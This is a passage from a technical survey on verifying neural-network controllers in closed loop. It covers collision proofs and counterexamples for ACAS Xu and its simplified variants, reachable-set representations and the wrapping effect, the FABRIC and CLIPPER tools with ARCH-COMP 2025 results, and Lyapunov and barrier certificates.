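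The compressed version consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time variable. Each takes the other five variables as inputs, has six layers of 50 neurons, and returns a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The first proofs about these networks concerned single outputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and tested it on ten properties the networks should have, such as advising a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. The verification competition still uses all ten, according to Ladner and colleagues. Researchers check the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which gives 186 cases.

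All ten are open-loop properties. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the controller avoids a collision from every starting position. Several teams then analysed the closed loop, but Bak and Tran point out that these analyses covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

### Closed-loop proofs for simpler systems

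Julian and Kochenderfer covered a whole operating region, but for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which have fewer continuous variables than ACAS Xu. Their VerticalCAS analysis assumes that the intruder flies level. HorizontalCAS fixes the speeds at 200 feet per second for the own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. In both, the unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

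The forward search for VerticalCAS starts with every tile at which 40 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. At each step it adds the highest and lowest tiles, because an intruder can also appear from above or below with less warning.

The search tightens the plant's bounds by tracking a combination of variables. Let h be the intruder's relative altitude, v the own aircraft's vertical rate and a its acceleration. One second later,

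h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

Separate limits on h′ and v′ would allow a high acceleration in one and a low acceleration in the other. In 2h′ + v′, the acceleration cancels, leaving 2h − v. Limits on this sum cut off parts of the box that no single acceleration can reach, which removes false links.

If pilots follow each advisory at its average acceleration, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The set of reachable tiles settles 29 seconds later, with a separation of 530 feet.

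Once the pilot could react up to three seconds late, the search found paths to a collision. To model this delay, each node must include the last three advisories, which can come in up to 729 sequences. On the collision paths, the pilot follows an outdated advisory and crosses the intruder's altitude, the network reverses its advice, and the cycle repeats. A rule that blocks a second reversal removed the collisions from the reachable set.

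HorizontalCAS needed 14.8 billion verifier queries for its 74.1 million tiles. The analysis proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but the proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates. They trained new networks on a table that alerts more readily, and the proof then held for turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof failed again with position errors of up to 5 per cent, because many tiles allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the graph contained endless reversals. It also failed for an intruder as fast as the own aircraft, because the over-approximation let the intruder close in faster than it really could.

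Checking networks against a control envelope needs no tile graph and has also exposed failures in vertical advisories. Teuber and colleagues proved that two advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", are safe; the proofs took 0.35 and 0.28 hours respectively. For others they found regions of counterexamples. In one, the network's advisory switches directly from a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

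### The backward search on ACAS Xu

Extending the HorizontalCAS grid to cover the speeds in ACAS Xu would take far too long. The own aircraft can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. Steps of 50 feet per second would multiply the number of tiles by 22 × 24 = 528, to about 39 billion. At the same rate per tile, the network queries alone would take almost 14 years of processor time, and probably longer because the ACAS Xu networks are larger.

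Bak and Tran reduced the work in two ways. They searched backwards from collisions, so they never had to examine states that can't lead to one. They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Every state in a grid box then produces the same input, so running the network once gives the exact advisory for the whole box, without a verifier.

The search works as follows:

1. Divide all the collision states into small pieces. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 pieces. Five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion bring the total to 1,267,200.
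2. For each piece, compute the set of states one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate, the positions and velocities of the two aircraft form an eight-variable linear system, so this step is exact.
3. Run the network on every grid box that this earlier set touches. Keep the boxes where it gives the advisory that step 2 assumed.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop when none are left, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.
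5. If the search gets out of range, choose a starting state from the result and simulate the original networks from there, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, halve the rounding steps and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that repeated halving eventually produces either a real collision or a proof that the rounded system is safe. If the original system is unsafe from a whole region of starting states, a fine enough grid will have a piece that lies entirely within the set of collisions reached from that region.

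Running the network on rounded states also avoids a source of looseness in other backward methods. Those methods need a region over which to bound the network, so they first compute every state from which some permitted action leads to the target set, then bound the network over those states. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) show in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* that splitting this region tightens the bounds only for the current step, because steps further back in time again need one bound for the whole region. Splitting the target set keeps the regions small at every step. By doing both, they reduced the approximation error almost tenfold for the same computing time.

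In the collision Bak and Tran found where the own aircraft turns back into the intruder's path, the intruder starts 61,462 feet away and approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. Both are at the same altitude. The networks give "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then command a weak right turn and hold it for most of the next minute. After 61 seconds, the aircraft are 254 feet apart. If both had flown straight from the start, they would have passed more than 4,200 feet apart, so the collision happens only because the system commands a turn.

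In another failure, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this collision.

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft, so they repeated the search for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks, at 964 feet per second.

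The proof for fast aircraft is weaker than the counterexamples. It applies to networks that receive rounded states, so a real system would have to include the rounding for the guarantee to hold. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

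For the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, the search proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, using at most about two hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis took 227 hours, but their proof covers networks that receive unrounded states.

Bak and Tran's finding applies to the 45 research networks that compress an early prototype of the ACAS Xu tables. They didn't search the tables themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the collisions come from compression or from mistakes already in the tables. It also doesn't cover the later version of ACAS Xu developed by the standards group RTCA SC-147, or the hybrid design in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which combines a network with a lookup table.

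## Propagating sets of states through the loop

Set propagation avoids rounding to whole tiles. It starts with a set X₀ containing all the initial states, computes a set X₁ containing every state the loop can reach from X₀ in one step, then computes X₂ from X₁, and so on. For the vehicle loop x⁺ = 0.8x, the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 becomes 0.16 to 0.24 and then 0.128 to 0.192. The interval moves steadily towards the centre line, whereas the tile graph contained a path in which the vehicle stays between 0.2 and 0.3 forever.

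If Xₜ contains every true state at step t and the one-step calculation is sound, then Xₜ₊₁ contains every true state at step t + 1. The loop is safe up to step T if none of the sets X₀ to X_T touches the unsafe region, and it reaches a goal if one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal. If a set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive. If a later set fits inside an earlier one, the sets computed so far also contain every future state. However, each run covers only one starting set, not every tile at once.

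### The wrapping effect

An interval is the natural shape for a set of states when there is only one state variable. Sets in two or more variables can be represented by different shapes, of which boxes are the easiest to store and to pass to a network verifier. But boxes work badly for a plant that rotates its state, as an oscillator does with position and velocity.

Take the map that turns the plane by 45 degrees:

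x₁⁺ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, x₂⁺ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Rotating a square with corners at (±1, ±1) by 45 degrees gives a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, √2 from the centre. The smallest axis-aligned box around the diamond is a square with sides √2 times as long as the original's. The next step rotates this larger square and puts a new box around the result. After eight steps, the box's sides have grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16 and its area by a factor of 256, while the true set has turned through 360 degrees and is the original square again.

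Each box in this calculation is the smallest that contains the rotated set. The boxes grow because each one adds corners outside that set, and the next step treats those corners as reachable states. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that this growth, called the wrapping effect, can compound significantly in a closed loop. The boxes can grow even when the system is stable. Suppose the plant also shrinks every distance by a factor of 0.8 per step. After eight steps the true square has shrunk to 17 per cent of its original size, but the computed box is 2.7 times as large as the original.

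### Shapes that keep relations between variables

A zonotope writes every state variable as a linear function of shared factors, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. The original square is x₁ = α₁, x₂ = α₂. After one rotation it is

x₁ = (α₁ − α₂)/√2, x₂ = (α₁ + α₂)/√2.

Each variable can still reach √2, but they can't both reach it at once, because x₁ = √2 requires α₂ = −1 and x₂ = √2 requires α₂ = 1. After eight rotations the formulas are again x₁ = α₁ and x₂ = α₂, so the set has not grown.

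Shared factors also preserve the link between state and action. On the vehicle's tile from 0.5 to 0.6, write x = 0.55 + 0.05α. If the network stays within 0.1 of the reference controller u = −2x, its output is −1.1 − 0.1α + 0.1β, where β is a new factor for the error. The plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u then gives

x⁺ = 0.44 + 0.04α + 0.01β,

which lies between 0.39 and 0.49. With separate ranges for x and u, the next state could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.51. Every approximation adds another factor, so a tool has to merge the smaller ones from time to time, and some wrapping comes back.

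Zonotopes have flat sides and fit curved sets poorly. A polynomial zonotope allows products of factors, so it can describe a piece of a parabola exactly, as x₁ = α, x₂ = α². The reachability tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for loops with neural networks. The tool Flow* uses Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial in the starting state plus a range for the error. Linear bound propagation can also run across time steps, bounding every later variable above and below by linear functions of the starting state.

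| Representation | Description of the state at step t | Relations it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Box | A range for each variable | None |
| Zonotope | Linear functions of shared factors | Linear relations between variables |
| Polynomial zonotope | Polynomials in shared factors | Linear and curved relations |
| Taylor model | Polynomials in the starting state, plus error ranges | Linear and curved relations, except within the error ranges |
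| Linear bounds | A lower and an upper linear function of the starting state | Linear relations to the starting state |

For the rotating square, linear bounds still give a box at each step, but they compute it from the original square instead of the previous box, so its side is never more than √2 times the original square's.

The choice of polynomial also affects how tight the enclosure is. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare two ways to replace a smooth function with a polynomial and a proven error bound. A Taylor polynomial matches the function closely around one point, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial fits it over the whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. The Chebyshev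 enclosure of the same degree is only 1.3 times as wide. The Taylor series converges only within 0.2 of the centre, which is the distance to the nearest complex number at which the function becomes infinite. Sharp sigmoid switches in a controller also have such points close to the real line, so Taylor enclosures have the same problem there.

The effect is milder in closed loop. With polynomials of degree 4, the Chebyshev version could handle starting sets 7 to 22 per cent wider than the Taylor version could on a pendulum and on two oscillators with state-dependent damping. The gain reached 67 per cent for a cart whose network controller contains sharp switches. For each oscillator, Xie and Alanwar also chose a starting set too wide for the Taylor version but within the Chebyshev version's limit. The Taylor sets blew up after 17 and 21 of the 100 steps, while the Chebyshev sets proved the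 specification. The choice of polynomial can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds, though these cases don't show how often. The choice makes no difference when the plant is polynomial, and Xie and Alanwar measured no gain for a ReLU controller.

### Splitting the set

These methods also use tiling to keep sets small. Everett divides the work between a propagator, which bounds the result for one set, and a partitioner, which determines how to cut the set into pieces. The combined result is the union of the results for the pieces.

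One partitioner for neural networks uses simulation to avoid unnecessary cuts to the input set. It runs the network on random inputs and records the smallest box containing the outputs. If the computed output set for a piece of the input set lies inside that box, dividing the piece further can't shrink the final bounding box, so the partitioner stops dividing it.

Splitting the starting set delays wrapping but doesn't stop it. If the rotating square starts as a 10 by 10 grid of small squares, their boxes together span 2.5 times the original side after eight steps, compared with 16 times for a single box. After sixteen steps, they span 26.5 times the original side. Doubling the number of pieces along each side offsets only two steps of growth.

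Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore let the partitioner make new cuts during the motion, where the boxes are growing. Their contraction-guided algorithm handles each box as follows during one control interval:

1. Compute how the box changes over a small first fraction γ of the interval.
2. Divide the new width by the old one to get a growth factor C, and predict a growth of C^(1/γ) over the whole interval.
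3. If the predicted width exceeds a limit that the user has chosen, go back to the start of the interval, halve the box along every axis and treat each piece separately.
4. Otherwise, compute the box at the end of the interval.

With γ = 0.1, a box that grows by 3 per cent in the first tenth of the interval is predicted to grow by about 34 per cent over the whole interval (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A poor prediction can make the analysis slower or less precise, but it can't make the result unsound, because step 4 doesn't rely on it. A limit on the number of successive cuts bounds the number of pieces.

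Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so small pieces can reuse the bounds of a larger box that contains them. In a test covering 1.25 seconds of a four-variable vehicle model's motion, the adaptive algorithm made at most two levels of cuts and computed no new network bounds after the first level. The computation took 1.58 seconds, and the box around the final set had a volume of 1.69. Making all the cuts at the start took 1.85 seconds and gave a volume of 1.99. When the adaptive algorithm also bounded the network on the second-level pieces, the volume fell to 0.79 but the computation took 3.33 seconds. In this example, tighter network bounds reduced the volume more than better-placed cuts did.

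### Backward sets and FABRIC

Bak and Tran's backward search on ACAS Xu relied on rounded states. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) search backwards without rounding, for nonlinear plants with disturbances. The target can be an unsafe region or a goal. Disturbances can send the same state to different successors, so the paper distinguishes two sets. The may-set contains every state from which at least one possible motion ends in the target, and the must-set contains every state from which all possible motions do.

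For the vehicle, we can treat the network as the reference controller u = −2x plus an error of at most 0.2, so x⁺ lies within 0.02 of 0.8x. Suppose the target is the interval from 0.4 to 0.5. x⁺ is in the target for at least one allowed error when 0.8x is between 0.38 and 0.52, so the may-set runs from 0.475 to 0.65. It is in the target for every allowed error when 0.8x is between 0.42 and 0.48, so the must-set runs from 0.525 to 0.6.

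To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, the analysis has to over-approximate the may-set so that it misses no dangerous state. A proof that the system reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the must-set, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal.

FABRIC's algorithm for the may-set first bounds the network over the whole operating region, then refines that region. On |x| ≤ 1, the vehicle's action lies between −2.2 and 2.2, so any state that can reach the target lies between 0.18 and 0.72. Bounding the action again over this smaller interval narrows the range of states to between 0.416 and 0.664, and further rounds converge to the exact may-set. On an attitude-control problem with six state variables, refinement cut the volume of the computed set by a factor of about 200. The refined set was over 2,900 times smaller than the one from the earlier tool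 HyBReach-MILP, which often ran out of time.

For the must-set, the algorithms guess a box and then check it. One algorithm draws sample points from the may-set, keeps those that land in the target, and looks for the largest box within the convex hull of these points. It accepts the box only if a sound forward analysis shows that everything in the box ends up in the target, so the sampling doesn't weaken the proof. This algorithm gave the largest boxes in most of the harder tests.

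FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis by dividing a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. The system reaches its goal if the forward set after F steps lies inside the must-set computed B steps back from the goal. It avoids the unsafe region if no forward set intersects that region and the last forward set does not intersect any may-set computed up to B steps back from the unsafe region. The forward sets therefore grow for only F steps instead of T.

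The table gives running times in seconds. Each range covers three network sizes. TORA is a cart that a rotating actuator stabilises, and the unicycle is a simple model of a car.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2–3 | 10–17 | 6–9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 |
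| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 |

A single forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When its two times are added, FABRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than the forward-only run on the unicycle, about half as fast on attitude control and roughly eight times slower on TORA. On the unicycle it replaces only the last three of 50 forward steps, which suggests that the final steps take up most of the forward-only time. Akinwande and colleagues chose the numbers of forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating the choice to future work.

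### CLIPPER: one graph for plant and network

The forward tools differ in how they combine the plant with the network. CORA describes both with the same kind of set, which preserves the relations between them but limits how it can analyse the network. immrax and CROWN-Reach bound the two separately, which suits larger networks but requires translating between different descriptions. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly encode both in a mixed-integer program, which becomes slow to solve for large networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) presents CLIPPER, which applies linear bound propagation to both.

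CLIPPER first computes linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms. It evaluates each term on a grid and stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point, so that the surfaces joining these values enclose the function. It then chooses a slope and shifts a line with that slope until it lies below all the lower values, and constructs a line above all the upper values in the same way. The bound is sound for any slope, because a line below every lower value is also below the flat pieces that join them.

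Take x² between 0 and 1 with grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The upper values can be 0, 0.25 and 1. The lower values are 0.0625 less, because x² sags below the straight segments by up to that amount. With a slope of 1, the procedure gives

x − 0.3125 ≤ x² ≤ x.

Cutting the interval at 0.5 and choosing new slopes narrows the gap from 0.3125 to 0.0625 on both halves. Further cuts along the grid can't make it smaller, since 0.0625 is the error of the grid itself.

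The next stage links the plant and the network into one graph, repeated for every time step. CLIPPER can bound the states in this graph in two ways. Concrete reachability puts a box around the state after each step and starts the next step from that box, so it suffers from wrapping. Symbolic reachability carries linear bounds back through all the steps to the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves the relations between steps. It still needs the concrete boxes, because a linear bound on a curved function holds only over a stated range. CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default and symbolic reachability at steps where the boxes are too loose to prove the specification.

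If the bounds remain too loose, CLIPPER branches. It can fix the range of a neuron's input, as a network verifier does, or cut the set of states at any time step. After a cut at step 15, for example, it recomputes the later boxes separately for each piece and checks each piece against the specification. To choose a cut, it uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each option would help. In a comparison with 96 pieces, cutting intermediate states as well as the starting set gave final volumes 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer, respectively.

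CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition benchmarks, because most of the looseness came from the plant. On the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons were undecided in the first pass, so a better network verifier would have helped little.

### Results on the ARCH-COMP 2025 instances

ARCH-COMP is a competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, with a category for neural network controllers. The CLIPPER study uses the 12 instances in that category from 2025, which come from nine systems. In four of the instances, sampled trajectories indicated that the specification was false, so the tools could only compute a reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues count the other eight specifications as true. For the quadrotor and the spacecraft, no tool found a proof, so the only evidence is that sampling found no violation.

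The table gives running times in seconds for the three tools that handled the most instances. A dash means the tool failed or its sets were too loose.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specification counted as true* | | | | | |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
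| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |
| *Specification false, set only* | | | | | |
| TORA 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| TORA 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |

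CLIPPER handled ten instances, CORA eight and immrax seven, while CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify handled four each. CLIPPER certified six specifications, CORA five and immrax three. CLIPPER handled two instances that CORA didn't, attitude control and the airplane. It certified the specification for attitude control, but for the airplane it only computed a set of reachable states.

CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also three to fourteen times faster on the unicycle and the two navigation problems. These vehicles turn, which rotates the set of states, and CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason for the difference. They attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to how its computation grows with the number of state variables and network size.

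CLIPPER's developers ran the comparison themselves and had to change CROWN-Reach's source code to make it analyse discrete steps. They checked the other tools' settings against those used in the competition and found that CORA had been running with general defaults, so they reran it with the competition's settings for each benchmark. Its verdicts stayed the same, but the sets it computed became smaller. On cruise control they had to use a less precise setting because CORA crashed with the original one.

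The competition defines its plants in continuous time, but this study replaced them with forward Euler steps, x⁺ = x + δ × (rate of change at x), which can behave quite differently. For example, an oscillator with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ keeps its amplitude, but each Euler step multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²). With steps of 0.1 seconds, the amplitude grows by a factor of 2.7 over 20 seconds.

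The cart in TORA is an oscillator of this kind, and the actuator can change its acceleration by at most 0.1. The CLIPPER study lists a step of one second for TORA 1, with x₁ starting between 0.6 and 0.7, x₂ starting between −0.7 and −0.6, and safe limits of ±2. With these values, x₁ falls below −2.3 at the third step from every starting state, so the specification can't hold. Five tools still certified it, most likely because they ran with a different step from the one listed.

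These verdicts do not automatically apply to the original plants, because a specification may fail for the Euler version and hold in continuous time, or the reverse. Xie and Alanwar describe how to extend a guarantee to the continuous plant. At every step, the analysis adds a set that contains the difference between the discrete formula and the true motion. The guarantee then holds at the sampling instants, and the motion between them needs a further enclosure.

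## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

A proof that a system is safe for T steps doesn't show that it is safe at step T + 1. For example, suppose the loop x⁺ = 1.1x has starting states |x| ≤ 0.1 and safe region |x| ≤ 1. After 24 steps |x| is at most 0.985, so a tool that checks only 24 steps would correctly prove them all safe. At step 25 the state can reach 1.08, which is outside the safe region.

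An invariant set can prove safety for unlimited time. Suppose a set S contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and one step from anywhere in S ends in S. The first step then ends in S, so the second does too, and so on, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. It is enough to check one step from every state in S, which can be done tile by tile.

If the network's error can shift the vehicle's next position by up to 0.02 metres, the loop is x⁺ = 0.8x + d with |d| ≤ 0.02. The interval |x| ≤ 1 maps into |x| ≤ 0.82, so it is invariant. With more state variables, a box is often not invariant. For example, the earlier loop x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ converges to zero, but its first step moves a corner of a square outside the square. Designers therefore usually define an invariant set as all states where some function of the state is below a given level.

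### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V acts like an energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

For the two-variable loop above, the larger of |x₁|/4 and |x₂| is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by at least a quarter at every step. If V decreases throughout an invariant set around the target, every trajectory that starts there converges to the target. The set is then part of the region of attraction, all the states from which the loop converges.

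Verifiers work on boxes, while the natural invariant sets have the form V(x) < ρ. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues bridge the two with a condition to check on every tile of a box B around the target:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B.

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the rate of decrease. A tile passes if the lower bound on V is at least ρ, since its states are then outside the claimed set of states in B with V below ρ, or if the bounds prove both the decrease and the return to B. If every tile passes, each step from a state in the claimed set ends in that set, so the set is invariant. Without the requirement that x⁺ lies in B, a step could leave the box and reach a state where nobody has checked the decrease.

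Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, instead require the decrease in V on every tile of the box. They then compute the smallest value of V in the ring outside the box that the system can reach from the box in one step, and claim the guarantee for the set where V is below that value. The tutorial calls proving the decrease over a whole box overly conservative, because the decrease can fail in a corner that the final set doesn't include.

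For the vehicle, one candidate is V(x) = x². On the tile 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6, bounding the two terms separately gives V(x⁺) ≤ (0.48 + 0.02)² = 0.25 and V(x) ≥ 0.25. These bounds show only that the change in V is at most 0, which doesn't prove a strict decrease, although the true change is never above −0.0736. Splitting the tile at 0.55 and repeating the calculation gives a change of at most −0.038 on the lower half and −0.052 on the upper half, which proves a strict decrease on both.

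In continuous time, the gradient of V times the velocity of the state must be negative. The motion must also point inwards wherever the claimed set touches the edge of the box.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It is non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the system never crosses from one side to the other. In discrete time, the condition on each tile is

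h(x) < 0, or else h(x⁺) ≥ 0.

For the vehicle, h(x) = 1 − x² is a barrier function. Wherever |x| ≤ 1, the next state has h(x⁺) ≥ 1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33. The condition is no harder to meet at the target than elsewhere, because the value of a barrier function doesn't have to increase at every step. But the condition doesn't show that the vehicle ever approaches the centre line.

The continuous-time version requires ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some positive constant α. This allows h to decrease, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

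A control barrier function only requires that some permitted action satisfy this inequality at each state. If the action enters the plant equations linearly, the best action is at a corner of the permitted range, so a verifier only has to try the corners. A successful check proves that a safe action always exists, but the network may still output an unsafe one. To guarantee that the controlled system is safe, the designer must check the inequality with the network's own action or add a filter that overrides unsafe actions.

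When h is itself a neural network, the verifier has to bound its gradient. Earlier work often gave the whole condition to satisfiability solvers for nonlinear arithmetic, which limited the size of the network and the number of state variables. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, avoid those solvers. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. They bound each matrix by linear functions, combine the bounds using the linear rules for products, and do the same with the plant equations. Where the result is too loose, they split the region and try again. Their regions are simplices, which generalise triangles to higher dimensions, instead of boxes. The method handled larger networks than the satisfiability solvers did, and it isn't restricted to ReLU neurons.

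### The tiles around the target

The decrease condition fails near the target. For the vehicle, the largest possible value of V(x⁺) is (0.8|x| + 0.02)², which is below x² only if |x| is greater than 0.1. At x = 0.05, for example, a disturbance of 0.02 moves the vehicle to 0.06. Some permitted disturbances violate the condition in this zone, so no tile size can make it provable. Just outside the zone, the tiles must be very small. If V(x⁺) and V(x) are bounded separately, a tile that starts at x = a passes only if its width is less than (a − 0.1)/4.

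The problem remains even without the disturbance. With x⁺ = 0.8x, V decreases everywhere except at x = 0, where it stays at zero. As in the tile graph, each tile's width must be less than a quarter of its distance from zero. Thirty-one tiles are enough to cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number of tiles can cover the range down to 0. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target for this reason.

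Leaving out a set gives a useful guarantee if the analyst also proves that the set is invariant. For the vehicle with disturbances, suppose the analyst excludes |x| ≤ 0.12. One step from this set ends within 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.116 of the target, so the vehicle can't leave. Outside the set, V decreases, and a vehicle that starts at |x| = 1 enters the set within 18 steps. This guarantee is called practical stability, which means that the state ends up near the target and stays there, but may never settle on it. In discrete time, the analyst has to check the excluded set separately, because the decrease of V outside the set doesn't rule out that a single step could jump from inside it to far outside.

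Continuous trajectories can't jump, which shortens the argument. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) checks the decrease of V only in the band where V lies between c₁ and c₂, and checks that motion at the edge of the box points inward. The paper proves that the sets V ≤ c₁ and V ≤ c₂ are then invariant and that every trajectory from the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. If the verifier finds a counterexample near either edge of the band, it moves that edge inward to exclude the counterexample. Tiles already proved remain valid because the narrower band contains no new states.

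Another remedy is to allow V a small increase. For the vehicle,

V(x⁺) ≤ 0.8V(x) + 0.0025

holds at every state with at least 0.0005 to spare, so sufficiently small tiles can prove it everywhere, including at the target. Applied repeatedly, it limits V to 0.0025/0.2 = 0.0125 in the long run, so |x| settles within 0.112. This is close to the 0.1 metres that the accumulation formula gives. The tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a general form of this inequality for plants with bounded disturbances.

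None of these remedies proves convergence to the target itself, but linearisation can if the network's error vanishes at the target. Suppose the loop is x⁺ = 0.8x + x². Within |x| ≤ 0.1, the size of the next state is at most (0.8 + 0.1)|x| = 0.9|x|, so V decreases at every nonzero state, however close to zero. Tiles then need to cover only the states further out. In several variables, the analyst splits the closed loop into a linear part and a remainder, finds a quadratic V that decreases for the linear part, and proves that the remainder is too small to cancel the decrease. If none of a ReLU network's neurons switches at the target, the network is exactly linear around it and the remainder comes from the plant alone.

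This argument fails if the network's action at the target is even slightly wrong, because the loop then comes to rest somewhere else or not at all. Li and colleagues (2025) guarantee the right action by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at x, then adding the correct resting action. They point out that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems mishandled this condition, which made those methods' convergence guarantees unsound. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also claims a method that satisfies the Lyapunov conditions right up to the target.

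### Learning the certificate with the controller

For a linear plant and controller, one can find a quadratic V by solving a matrix equation. No such formula exists for neural network controllers in general, so researchers often train V as a second network alongside the controller. The training doesn't have to be trustworthy, because checking the tiles shows whether the result is valid.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli proceed as follows:

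1. Train the controller to imitate a linear controller designed for the plant near the target.
2. Keep that controller fixed and train V until it decreases at most sampled states.
3. Train both networks together. Every ten rounds, follow gradients to find states where V increases, and add them to the training data.
4. Check the decrease on every tile. If some tiles fail, add the counterexamples to the data and return to step 3.

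The loss at a sampled state x is max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), so that state stops affecting training once V falls by at least δ between x and the next state x⁺. The first two steps are needed because joint training from random weights often fails to converge.

Some forms of V make part of the proof unnecessary. One such design is V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where the network G changes distances by a factor between μ and ν. V is then zero at the target and at least μ²|x|²/2 elsewhere, whatever the weights, so only the decrease of V needs checking. The ratio of ν to μ also limits how elongated the sets V < c can be. As c grows, an elongated set reaches the edge of the verified box sooner, so c must stay low. For a pendulum, with one training run per setting, the certified area was 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32.

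After the first proof, they check successive rings of tiles outside the training region, without retraining, until a ring fails. On the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821, the largest average among the six designs they compared. But on a vehicle following a circular path, a plain quadratic V had the largest certified area after expansion, averaging 56 against 24 for the design based on G, so a more flexible certificate doesn't always certify a larger area. The pendulum is also an easy plant, because its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts.

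#### Training on tiles instead of points

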